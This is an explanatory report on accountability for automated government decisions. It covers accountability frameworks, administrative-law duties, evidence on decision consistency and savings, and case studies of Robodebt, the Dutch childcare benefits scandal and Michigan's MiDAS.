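# Accountability and testing of automated decisions in public administration and legal process

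## What makes an automated government decision accountable?

Automated decision-making in government means using software to make an official decision, or a step that largely settles it. Agencies use it to calculate pensions and taxes, to match one set of records against another, to choose which claims to investigate and, more recently, to summarise files and draft letters. Australia's Administrative Review Council was already drawing up principles for the practice in 2004. *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that the Public Law Project had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making in the United Kingdom as of 2025.

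The law on official decisions developed around human officials. England and Wales have no specific legal framework for the state's use of automated decisions, according to the Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), and nobody has settled when an agency may lawfully use such a system to carry out a statutory function. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) records that New Zealand has no overarching law either. Anyone who wants to hold an agency to account for its software's decisions therefore has to rely mostly on older law.

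Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. When one official decides a case, it is fairly clear who owes that duty. It is less clear when software is used, because the decision then depends on people who may never meet, some of whom did their part years before the claimant applied.

### One benefit claim, from application to appeal

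Suppose a woman loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. She applies through an online form, where a narrowly worded question can keep a relevant fact out of her file. A data-matching program retrieves her past earnings from the tax office, and another program calculates her weekly rate from the formula in the statute. Sorting software sends simple claims straight to payment and queues the rest, and a risk score may flag hers for a fraud check. If an officer opens the file, software may already have prepared a summary, a recommendation and a draft letter. In some schemes, the program decides without an officer. Once she receives the benefit, software tracks whether she meets its conditions and may suspend or cancel her payments.

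If a claimant objects to a decision, another official in the agency may have to reconsider it before the claimant can go to an independent tribunal. According to the Law Commission, these internal reviews decide many more social security, immigration and tax claims than tribunals and courts do. For most people who object, the process ends inside the agency, and the reviewer may well see the same information on screen as the first officer did.

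The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the office that investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, treats software as part of a decision even when it only gathers facts or advises the person deciding. This broad scope is sensible because an officer who applies every rule correctly will still get a claimant's payment rate wrong if the earnings figure from the tax office is wrong.

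### Where the rule comes from, and who can read it

In a rule-based system, people have written every rule that turns inputs into an outcome. The program that calculates the weekly rate is usually rule-based. Its rules come from a statute and the agency's policies, and a lawyer can compare them with the Act line by line if the agency has written them in ordinary language as well as in code. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to link each rule to the section of the Act it came from, so that a checker can trace it.

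A risk score uses past cases to estimate how likely a case is to have some feature, such as an error or fraud. People choose the past cases and the feature to predict, but a statistical procedure sets the weights. A statistician can read a short formula with ten weights, but testing may be the only practical way to learn what a large model does. Even a readable score does not provide a legal reason for a decision. A high score on this woman's claim means that claims resembling hers often turned out to contain errors, which is a reason to look at her file but little evidence of what is in it.

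Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. An agency directs a model with written instructions, such as "summarise the claimant's medical evidence in 200 words". Although anyone can read the instructions, inspecting the trained model does not show how it will apply them to a particular file, and it may summarise the same file differently on a second run.

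A single claim can pass through three components: a score selects it, rules calculate the amount, and a language model drafts the letter. Openness to inspection therefore has to be assessed for each component, rather than for "the algorithm" as a whole.

### Who answers, and to whom

Most writers in this field borrow their account of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which predates the present wave of AI and concerns the European Union. Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or an ombudsman, and in looser forms a professional body or a group of citizens.

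The definition is deliberately narrow. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular body has to examine it. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Scholars disagree about whether the relationship must include sanctions. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions is essential, but prefers the milder word "consequences", because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone and still win redress for people. Kun (2025) agrees in *Can AI be Accountable?* and adds a final step, in which the forum's judgment leads to changes in the system. This step is especially important for software, because a program will repeat its mistake until someone corrects it, whereas an official who has lost an appeal may decide the next case differently.

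The actor must be a person or body rather than the program itself, because a program can print a reason but cannot owe a duty, lose its post or pay compensation. Kun often writes as if AI itself should answer, but in the mechanism he proposes, the forum questions a "responsible party". The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021) likewise counts the people and bodies that design or use the system as actors.

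Forums are easier to identify than actors. A South African court acted as a forum when it held that the automated vetting of applicants for a poverty-relief grant was unconstitutional. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains the ruling in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government's appeal was still pending in August 2026. Many people contribute to what a public body does, which makes the actor hard to identify. Bovens, following earlier work, calls this the problem of many hands and says an organisation's conduct is often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

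Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, people on unemployment benefit lose money if they repeatedly miss appointments or fail to search for work. Until April 2022, the statute provided that the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to meet these requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances. But nobody changed the software, and when an officer recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the program still cancelled the payment at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. The system cancelled the payments of 964 people before the department paused cancellations in July 2024, and of another 45 people after the pause.

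Several bodies played a part in cancelling the payments, but no one made the decision that the Act now required. The employment department had commissioned the amendment. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. A separate agency, Services Australia, ran the payments. Private employment firms under contract set most claimants' tasks and, at some stages, judged their excuses. The last officer in the process made a finding about an excuse but did not go on to consider the question that Parliament had added.

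Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organisation liable, so that it doesn't have to search for the individuals responsible. It can call the person at the top to answer for everyone below. It can hold any one member liable for the collective, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with modern ideas of fairness except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each official by his or her own contribution, which is the fairest approach but, in a case like this one, surely the most laborious.

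Australia's social security statute treats a computer's decision as the decision of the department's Secretary. OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, asks in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that new laws similarly name a person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. This guarantees that the forum has someone to summon, but it does not establish who made the mistake, and a Secretary who never saw the 964 files can explain little about any one of them. The OmbudsmanAssessed the organisations instead and found that both agencies had acted contrary to law. The problem of many hands arose again in the repairs, because the two agencies share responsibility for some of the recommendations, according to the *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) from DEWR, the employment department.

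In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's view, an agency that hires an outside firm to build a system keeps all its obligations. The supplier is accountable to the agency under a contract, but the agency is still accountable to the claimant. This arrangement works only if the contract gives the agency access to the records and the code, which it needs to meet its duty to explain.

The Ombudsman could demand information and pass judgment, and both agencies accepted all seven recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). But Parliament set no deadline when it ordered the Secretary in 2022 to issue protections for people who use digital employment services, and more than three years later the Secretary had not issued them.

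### The standards a forum applies

A forum needs standards to judge conduct against. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, sets duties that bind decision-makers whether or not they use a computer. The details vary by country, and the examples here come from Australia and the United Kingdom.

The agency must have legal authority. In Australia, a system that itself makes a decision under legislation needs express permission in a statute, according to OPC. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that give such permission, some with detailed safeguards and some with none. The royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme for raising welfare debts, had already criticised this piecemeal approach.

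The decision-maker must weigh what the statute makes relevant, ignore what it does not, and find out enough to decide. English lawyers trace the duty to inquire to the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which a minister overrode a local council's school plans without establishing whether the council could carry them out. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an official who leans heavily on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the present test is strict enough for this, since courts step in only where no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Huq replies that an authority must do more to meet the same test when it relies more on the machine. He may be right in principle, but a claimant would probably still succeed only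 where the agency had done almost no checking.

The person affected must have a hearing, which in benefit cases usually means notice of the problem and a chance to answer it in writing. For our claimant, that would mean a letter stating the tax office's earnings figure, and time to send payslips before payments stop. Since February 2026, UK law has given people rights to information, to make representations, to human intervention and to challenge when a significant decision is based solely on automated processing of personal data. Those particular safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI shaped the result.

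A person affected by an automated decision is owed reasons, though how detailed they must be depends on the statute. The agency should be able to show who made the decision, under what authority and how, in language that people without technical training can understand. "The system assessed you as ineligible" would not satisfy the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance.

When a statute grants discretion, the decision-maker may follow a policy but must be willing to depart from it when a case does not fit. Lawyers call a breach of this duty fettering. Fixed-rule software breaks this duty most easily because it applies the same criteria to unusual cases as to ordinary ones. The cancelled benefits are an example. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and the Ombudsman tells agencies to get outside legal advice before automating one. Legislatures can also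 loosen the rule. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a 2026 Australian bill on disability support that would let computers make determinations involving judgment. The article also reports on an aged-care tool, compulsory since November 2025, whose funding classifications human assessors could not override. The health department received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions, and the upper house passed a bill to return control to the assessors.

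Finally, someone with power to change the decision must be able to review it. A tribunal can often decide the claim afresh, while a court on judicial review considers only whether the decision was lawful. The Law Commission considers judicial review poorly suited to automated decisions. A likely reason is that a court normally examines one claimant's decision, while a fault in a program affects thousands of decisions.

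### Transparent, explainable, auditable, contestable

These four words describe qualities that an agency can easily have one at a time, though people often use each word as if it meant "accountable". In a hypothetical case, a program refuses our claimant's benefit, and she lives under one of four agencies, each of which has only one of these qualities.

- The transparent agency publishes its rules and source code for everyone. Her letter says "refused". The agency keeps no record of the data it used on her claim, and she has no appeal.
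- The explainable agency tells her that her recorded earnings were above the limit for her household. It publishes nothing, stores nothing an outsider could check, and will not reconsider.
- The auditable agency keeps a full audit trail, the stored record from which a decision can later be reconstructed step by step, and opens it to the state auditor alone. She learns nothing and can do nothing.
- At the contestable agency an official looks at her payslips and decides the claim afresh. Neither of them can find out how the program reached its answer.

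Research by Australia's information commissioner, reported by iTnews, found that only four of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so. Even when an agency publishes its rules, the Commonwealth Ombudsman points out, readers cannot tell from them whether the code applies them correctly.

An audit can close that gap, though its findings may be unwelcome. After the benefit cancellations came to light, the employment department commissioned a review of whether the rules in its system could "be clearly traced back to the law and policies governing it" (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review*, 2025). The reviewers, from Deloitte, could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound. At least in the cancellations, the system treated alike everyone whose failure an officer had recorded, but it applied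 the old rule. Auditors look for such consistency, which is close to what computer scientists call procedural regularity, applying one rule, fixed in advance, in the same way to every case.

Contestability corrects errors one claim at a time. The fourth claimant gets her money, but the program keeps rejecting claims from people in her position who never ask for a review.

### Checking the program before the next claim

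A verified testing protocol is a test procedure fixed in advance, whose execution and results someone other than the builder can confirm. Before anyone runs the program, the agency writes down the test cases, the correct answer to each with its source in law, the version of the program under test and what will count as failure, so that nobody can quietly drop an awkward case afterwards. An outsider then runs the tests, or repeats enough of them to trust the record. Other industries do this routinely. Kun cites mechanics who inspect cars under state approval and a university laboratory that checks whether different makers' network equipment works together. One test case might have been enough to expose the fault in the Australian benefit system. The government gave Parliament the example itself when it explained the amendment: a claimant at the last penalty stage misses a morning appointment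 without a good excuse and turns up the same afternoon. After April 2022 the program should have referred that case to an officer, but it would have cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to test again each time they modify a system. This fault arose because the law changed and the program did not, so agencies also need to repeat the tests whenever the law changes.

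## What do governments automate, and what do they gain?

Showing that software has improved official decisions requires knowing how well officials decided before, and few governments have measured this. Some of the best evidence comes from asylum and disability claims in the United States, where many judges hear similar cases and offices usually assign the cases at random or in rotation. So if two judges in the same office reach very different results, differences between their applicants are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

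### How much depends on the official

*Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later adjusted for factors such as the judge's experience and whether the applicant had dependants. Its report *Asylum* (2016) found that a representative applicant's chance of success still varied by 47 percentage points between judges, and by 57 points for people who first claimed asylum in court. GAO could not adjust for the strength of each claim, because the courts' database does not record it.

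These gaps describe judges near the two ends of the range, and do not show how often two judges would disagree about the same file. Two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on all of them or on none. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, tried to estimate how often judges would agree. For each of about 92,000 applications filed between 2007 and 2014, they picked a second judge sitting in the same court on the same day, and used the recorded facts to estimate how likely each judge was to grant asylum. The two judges would agree in about 78 per cent of cases under the assumption Auerbach and Sobel prefer about how far unrecorded evidence would push both judges the same way. Without any such assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 63 to 88 per cent.

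Auerbach and Sobel conclude that the earlier condemnation of the courts is "largely unsubstantiated". Their estimate is a useful corrective, but it probably overstates how consistent the judges are. They count every application that did not end in a grant as a refusal, although six in ten ended in withdrawal, abandonment or some other closure. A low grant rate also produces high agreement by chance. Judges in West Los Angeles granted 8.8 per cent of applications, and two judges who granted that share at random would agree 84 per cent of the time. In New York, where judges granted more than half, agreement drops to about 60 per cent if the unrecorded evidence adds nothing. Even at 78 per cent agreement, a different judge would have changed the result in more than one case in five.

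Agreement among judges does not prove that their decisions are accurate either. Immigration judges refused 94 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) by TRAC, a research project that publishes court records. Three-quarters of the 130 judges who had decided asylum cases throughout the period since 2021 had become stricter, by an average of 33 percentage points. Judges who refuse this many cases will agree with one another most of the time, whether or not their decisions are right.

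Disability judges at the Social Security Administration (SSA) also vary widely in how often they allow claims. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could differ by as much as 46 percentage points between a judge near the top of the range and one near the bottom. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) found that judges' rates ran from 6 to 95 per cent in fiscal year 2023, and that one office had a judge at 91 per cent and another at 21. When the agency's Appeals Council reviewed decisions by the 24 judges with the most extreme rates, it agreed with most of those judges over 70 per cent of the time. But the council asks only whether substantial evidence supports the decision and whether the judge made a legal error, so in a close case it could uphold either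 an award or a refusal.

The examiners who make the initial decisions differ less. The economist Nicole Maestas told a committee that their approval rates had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points after adjustment for the type of case (reported in ThinkAdvisor, 2012). Even so, *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) estimated that 23 per cent of applicants were on the margin, meaning that the result could depend on which examiner they were assigned.

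Governments can narrow these gaps without AI. The spread between disability judges shrank by 5 points between 2007 and 2015, and SSA officials credited quality reviews and training. *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards* (Garcia-Gomez, 2023) concludes that rule-based evaluation can also reduce the variation in awards, but not eliminate it.

### Catching errors in disability decisions

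Since 2017 the SSA has used a program called Insight to look for defects in written disability decisions. Insight extracts the findings from the text, compares them with the agency's records and alerts staff to about 30 kinds of possible problems. One check compares the claimant's date of birth with the age rule that the decision cites. The program does not propose an outcome, and staff decide whether each alert is right.

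The Social Security Administration (SSA) studied about 50,000 cases at the appeal stage, where analysts prepare recommendations for appeals judges and officers. The judges and officers sent back 12.6 per cent of cases from analysts who used the Insight software and 21.5 per cent from analysts who did not. Insight users also recorded slightly more errors per case (0.9 against 0.7), and their cases took 4.7 fewer days. These figures come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), which also reports that the program had cost over $3.4 million by then.

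The comparison does not establish that Insight caused the lower return rate, because analysts chose whether to use it and the more careful ones may have been more willing to try it. Insight also did not handle dismissals or partly favourable decisions, so the two groups may have had different cases. The agency could have avoided both problems by giving the program to a random half of its analysts first. A lower return rate means less rework inside the appeals office, but it does not establish that more claimants got the right answer. Of the 274 users who answered the inspectors' survey, 55 did not find the alerts accurate. The SSA's policy office had never checked the alerts against agency policy.

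Much of the credit belongs to work that came before the program. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the appeals office had replaced analysts' free-form notes with an electronic form, built on a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision. The office had also made hundreds of changes to its procedural guidance. Without those clearer rules and structured records, Insight would have had little to check a decision against. The office also set productivity standards, reorganised the flow of cases and cut the time a trainee needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. Its output rose from 94 finished cases per staff member in 2009 to 146 in 2013, years before Insight existed. An evaluator who compared only 2009 with 2018 would have credited the software with a gain that came from management.

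### Reaching people who do not apply

Many people who qualify for help never ask for it. Under automatic enrolment, an agency uses records it already holds to sign them up. The economists Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found that when Massachusetts stopped enrolling some people automatically in subsidised health insurance and required one extra step, enrolment fell by 33 per cent. The step disproportionately excluded people who were young, healthy or poor. Automatic enrolment needs only a reliable record of who qualifies and a rule that lets the agency act on it, not a prediction.

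Automatic clearing of criminal records works in the same way. In Michigan, where people had to petition a court, J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5 per cent of those eligible had a conviction set aside within five years. Pennsylvania passed the first state law for automatic sealing in 2018. Under such a law, a program searches court data for cases that meet the statute's conditions and marks them for sealing without a petition. The legislature must choose conditions that a database can record, such as the type of offence and the years since the last conviction, because a program cannot look up whether someone has reformed. People with old convictions benefit directly, but the program may miss someone whose court record lacks a date or an outcome, and that person may never learn why.

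During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to its poorest people but had no register from which to enrol them. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues used survey data to train a model to recognise patterns of poverty in mobile phone records, and the Novissi programme used the model to choose whom to pay. In this case the gain did come from prediction, which substituted for data the state lacked.

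The main measure of such a programme is its exclusion errors, the poor households it fails to pay. According to *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, from the poverty research centre J-PAL, the phone method made 4 to 21 per cent fewer of these errors than paying everyone in selected villages. If the village method had missed 50 of every 100 poor households, the phone method would have missed between 40 and 48. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the phone method would have made 9 to 35 per cent more exclusion errors than methods that rely on a full social registry. The researchers found no unfair disadvantage to women or to any ethnic, religious or age group. But about 15 per cent of households had no phone, and no improvement to the model would have reached them. Phone data was a good choice for an emergency, but a government with a few years to prepare would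 probably do better to build the registry.

### Saving time

Claims about speed rest on staff estimates or on counts of finished work, which are very different kinds of evidence. In a UK government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot, a language-model assistant, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Staff who finish a draft early may work on other cases, check the draft, or do little with the extra time.

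Staff can also fail to notice a gain. The SSA's records showed faster processing for appeals analysts who used Insight, but only 75 of the 204 appeals staff in the inspectors' survey said it made them faster. At the hearing stage, where writers draft the decisions, seven of 70 said it made them faster and 16 said it slowed them down. One user said most alerts came after the decision was complete, so fixing a problem meant rewriting part of it.

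Counts of finished work are better evidence, but they seldom isolate the software's effect. In March 2026 the SSA announced that its backlog of disability claims had fallen from 1.27 million to 830,000 in 20 months, and it attributed the fall to recent upgrades. It had processed 2.3 million claims in fiscal year 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before, and cut almost 45 days from the average wait for an initial decision since January 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). Claimants gain from a shorter wait, but a backlog also shrinks when fewer people apply or when an agency moves staff from other work, and the announcement offers no comparison group. A fast refusal also saves no one time if the claimant then wins on appeal. Jack Smalligan, who helps lead an expert task force on the subject, warns in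 the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits* announcement that the SSA should not cut staff on the assumption that AI will make up for the loss.

Prediction can help with speed when it changes only the order in which staff handle cases. The SSA's appeals office built a model to estimate which pending claims were likely to succeed, and staff generally took those first. The model was not very accurate. It marked about 10 per cent of cases as likely awards, when the usual rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5 to 3 per cent. The office hid the estimates from the people deciding the claims to avoid influencing them. An error therefore made other claimants wait somewhat longer but did not deprive anyone of a benefit, so this was a much safer use of a weak model than a fraud risk score that triggers an investigation.

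### Finding obsolete law

Agencies also spend time on duties that nobody remembers creating. San Francisco's codes and resolutions run to about 16 million words, and until recently the city could search them only by keyword. Stanford University's RegLab built a program called STARA that splits a legal code into separate provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references each one depends on. A language model then judges whether each provision fits the user's description. According to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025), STARA found 528 reports required by the city's laws. One was a report, due every two years, on newspaper racks that the city has since removed from its streets.

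San Francisco could change 488 of these requirements by passing an ordinary law, according to Apolitical. Lawyers checked every result by hand. After consulting each department, the San Francisco City Attorney's Office (2025) proposed deleting or merging 174 of the requirements.

On single bodies of law, such as the US Code, STARA found nearly every relevant provision, including hundreds missing from the best lists compiled by people, but *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that nobody had yet assessed it on surveys of all fifty states. The search also found all 111 of San Francisco's known commissions and 33 more. The city attorney said that the office would probably never have attempted the job without the language model. Nobody appears to have measured how many staff hours the deleted reports used to take.

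Persuading the legislators probably took far longer than the city attorney's office had hoped. By June 2026 the proposal filled 362 pages, and its official summary omitted some of the changes. The board's clerk said that she and a member of her staff could not always work out what the text altered, and one supervisor asked Anthropic's Claude for help (Mission Local, 2026). The board postponed the vote. Over the next two weeks it restored several reports, including one on domestic violence data, and in July it passed the ordinance by seven votes to four (Mission Local, 2026). City staff will have fewer reports to write, but the ordinance also reduced the audit of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. That audit looks much like the one on newspaper racks in a list of reporting duties, but one supervisor opposed the change as a loss to civil liberties.

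### Why forecast savings differ from audited savings

A forecast of savings typically multiplies the time saved per case by the number of cases and the cost of staff. An auditor looks for money the agency no longer spends, or for work it would not otherwise have finished. Insight illustrates several ways the forecast can differ from what an auditor finds.

The forecast may assume that everyone will use the program. When use was voluntary, analysts used Insight 55 to 60 per cent of the time, and the appeals judges and officers used it about 25 per cent of the time. The forecast may also be based on the wrong measure. The 4.7 days measure how long a case stayed in the office, and it probably spent most of that time waiting, so multiplying them by a daily salary would produce a large and meaningless figure. Costs also continue after the launch, and the SSA had not estimated the cost of maintaining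 the new version.

Agencies often have not collected the data that would test their forecasts. The SSA expected Insight to improve draft decisions at the hearing stage, so that the Appeals Council would send fewer of them back. It recorded how often staff ran the program and which alerts appeared, but not whether fewer decisions came back, so the inspectors could not tell whether the forecast was right. By February 2019 the agency was telling them that Insight could not guarantee a reduction. Outsiders are no better able to check. GAO recommended in 2017 that the SSA publish measures of how accurate and consistent its judges' decisions are, but as of August 2024 the agency had decided to keep its measures private.

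Some costs never appear in the agency's budget, such as the wages a claimant loses to attend an appeal. Others appear there years later. An agency that uses software to pursue overpayments may count each demand as a saving, but it must repay the money it collected if the demands were unlawful, as the Australian government had to do after Robodebt.

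## How did the best-documented failures happen?

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in the May 2015 budget, when the government adopted a package of welfare measures that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by using tax records to find people it had overpaid. In June 2026 the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved the latest compensation for the scheme's victims and called it "a fiasco in public administration".

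Courts and inquiries have examined Robodebt and three other schemes closely enough to locate the first error in each. The error might be in the law or an agency's reading of it, the data, the program, a statistical model, or the procedure for dealing with the people affected. An agency needs to know which, because fixing the code doesn't help if the code accurately applies an unlawful rule.

### Robodebt

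Under Australian social security law, a person's benefit depends on their earnings in each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, such as a year. Robodebt spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, Robodebt flagged a possible overpayment.

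Suppose a warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, correctly reporting that he earned nothing. The program divides his $26,000 pay for the year by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight. By that figure, he failed to declare $1,000 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefit, or $13,000 in all.

The size of the false debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as earnings rise. Under a simplified rule, the full benefit might be $600 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, so someone who earns $1,000 a fortnight would get only $150. The program would calculate that the agency had overpaid the worker by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over 13 fortnights, even though he owes nothing.

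The inputs and the division in this calculation are correct. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay, but it fails for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to need a benefit for part of a year. An expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme explained in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

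An average could have been a reasonable prompt to ask someone a question, but Robodebt required people to supply enough information to explain the discrepancy, and if they did not, the agency determined that there was a debt. Ordinarily, a government that claims a debt has to prove it. The scheme also reached back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. People might therefore need payslips from employers they had left years before. The government collected the money from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts.

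Government lawyers identified the legal problem before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department advised that the statute called for actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, two ministers received a briefing which stated that the plan would need legislation. Yet by 3 March, the proposal drafted for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and that income would be assessed the same way as before.

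The royal commission found that last statement false, in a passage that Beach quotes. It also found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. Morrison rejected the commission's findings against him. Robodebt's first error was legal, and officials had written advice about it months before the program began to raise debts.

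Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling settled only one person's case. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, by which time it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The commission found that the human services minister, Alan Tudge, instead used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which it called an abuse of power. It also found that officials had used deception to obtain a report on the scheme from the Ombudsman. The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November 2019.

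By then it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it agreed to repay what it had collected and add $112 million. The commission's inquiry later uncovered thousands of new documents, and two members of the class action sought to reopen the settlement to claim misfeasance in public office. An official commits this wrong by knowingly or recklessly exceeding their powers and harming someone.

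The second settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026, is worth up to $548.5 million. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs. The New Daily (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed $1,750 without further proof, or seek more by documenting their losses. Where a false debt contributed to someone's death, relatives and others close to that person can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. People whose debt the agency calculated from income details they supplied in answer to a Robodebt letter get nothing. The last individual payments should arrive by July 2028.

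The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure is the sum of the $1.763 billion in unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about $1 billion that the government claimed but never collected. The two settlements alone cost about $660 million, before the cost of running the scheme and the inquiry, so a measure meant to raise money still lost a great deal of it.

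### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays working parents an allowance towards childcare. Over several years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). Commentators on automated government often cite the case as a failure of AI, because the tax authority used a statistical model to look for suspect applications.

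According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), this risk classification model scored each application by how likely it was to be inaccurate. Dual nationality counted as a risk factor. Selecting families for checks on that basis was discriminatory even if the check found nothing. But a risk score does not determine how much a family must repay. If officials had examined the flagged files fairly and asked only for money the family owed, parents who were wrongly flagged would have lost some time, worried, and perhaps dealt with a few letters.

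The ruinous sums came from the recovery rules, which the tax authority read as all or nothing. Suppose a family had received €10,000 on condition that the parents contributed €1,000 themselves, and they could prove only €800. The authority would demand back the whole €10,000, rather than an amount in proportion to the missing €200. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

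Officials made matters worse by assuming fraud when parents made minor paperwork errors, such as sending a document late (DutchNews, 2023). The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, told a parliamentary inquiry that "the government applies the word fraud to anyone who makes a misstep" (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). He had criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents in 2017, two years before the court changed its position.

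Parliament examined the affair twice. Its first report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges all had a part in what happened (DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020)). The report led to the cabinet's resignation in January 2021. The second, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law") (2024), examined three decades of anti-fraud policy. Its first conclusion is that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending legislation laid the basis for much of the misery.

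This ordering seems right. The model helped determine which families the tax authority checked, and because it used nationality, some groups faced more than their share of checks. But a family reported in a tip-off would have faced the same demand for the full amount. Removing the model would have changed which families were harmed, while a proportionate recovery rule would have prevented most of the financial ruin.

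### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraudulent claims. The state wanted to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan STPP (2024), a science and technology policy programme. The system cost about US$50 million.

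MiDAS compared what employers and claimants had reported and sent questionnaires about any mismatch. It could treat a missing reply as a sign of fraud, make a fraud finding and impose the penalty without an official looking at the case. It also searched six years of old claims, some from 2007, so many of the people it questioned had long since stopped claiming and had little reason to expect a letter. The agency then seized wages, tax refunds and other assets.

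Mismatches between two sets of records are common, and most have innocent explanations, such as an employer reporting a payment late or a claimant misunderstanding a question. Fraud requires intent, which a wage record cannot show. The state's first error was therefore procedural, because it accepted a mismatch and a missed deadline in place of evidence of intent. The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person check the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

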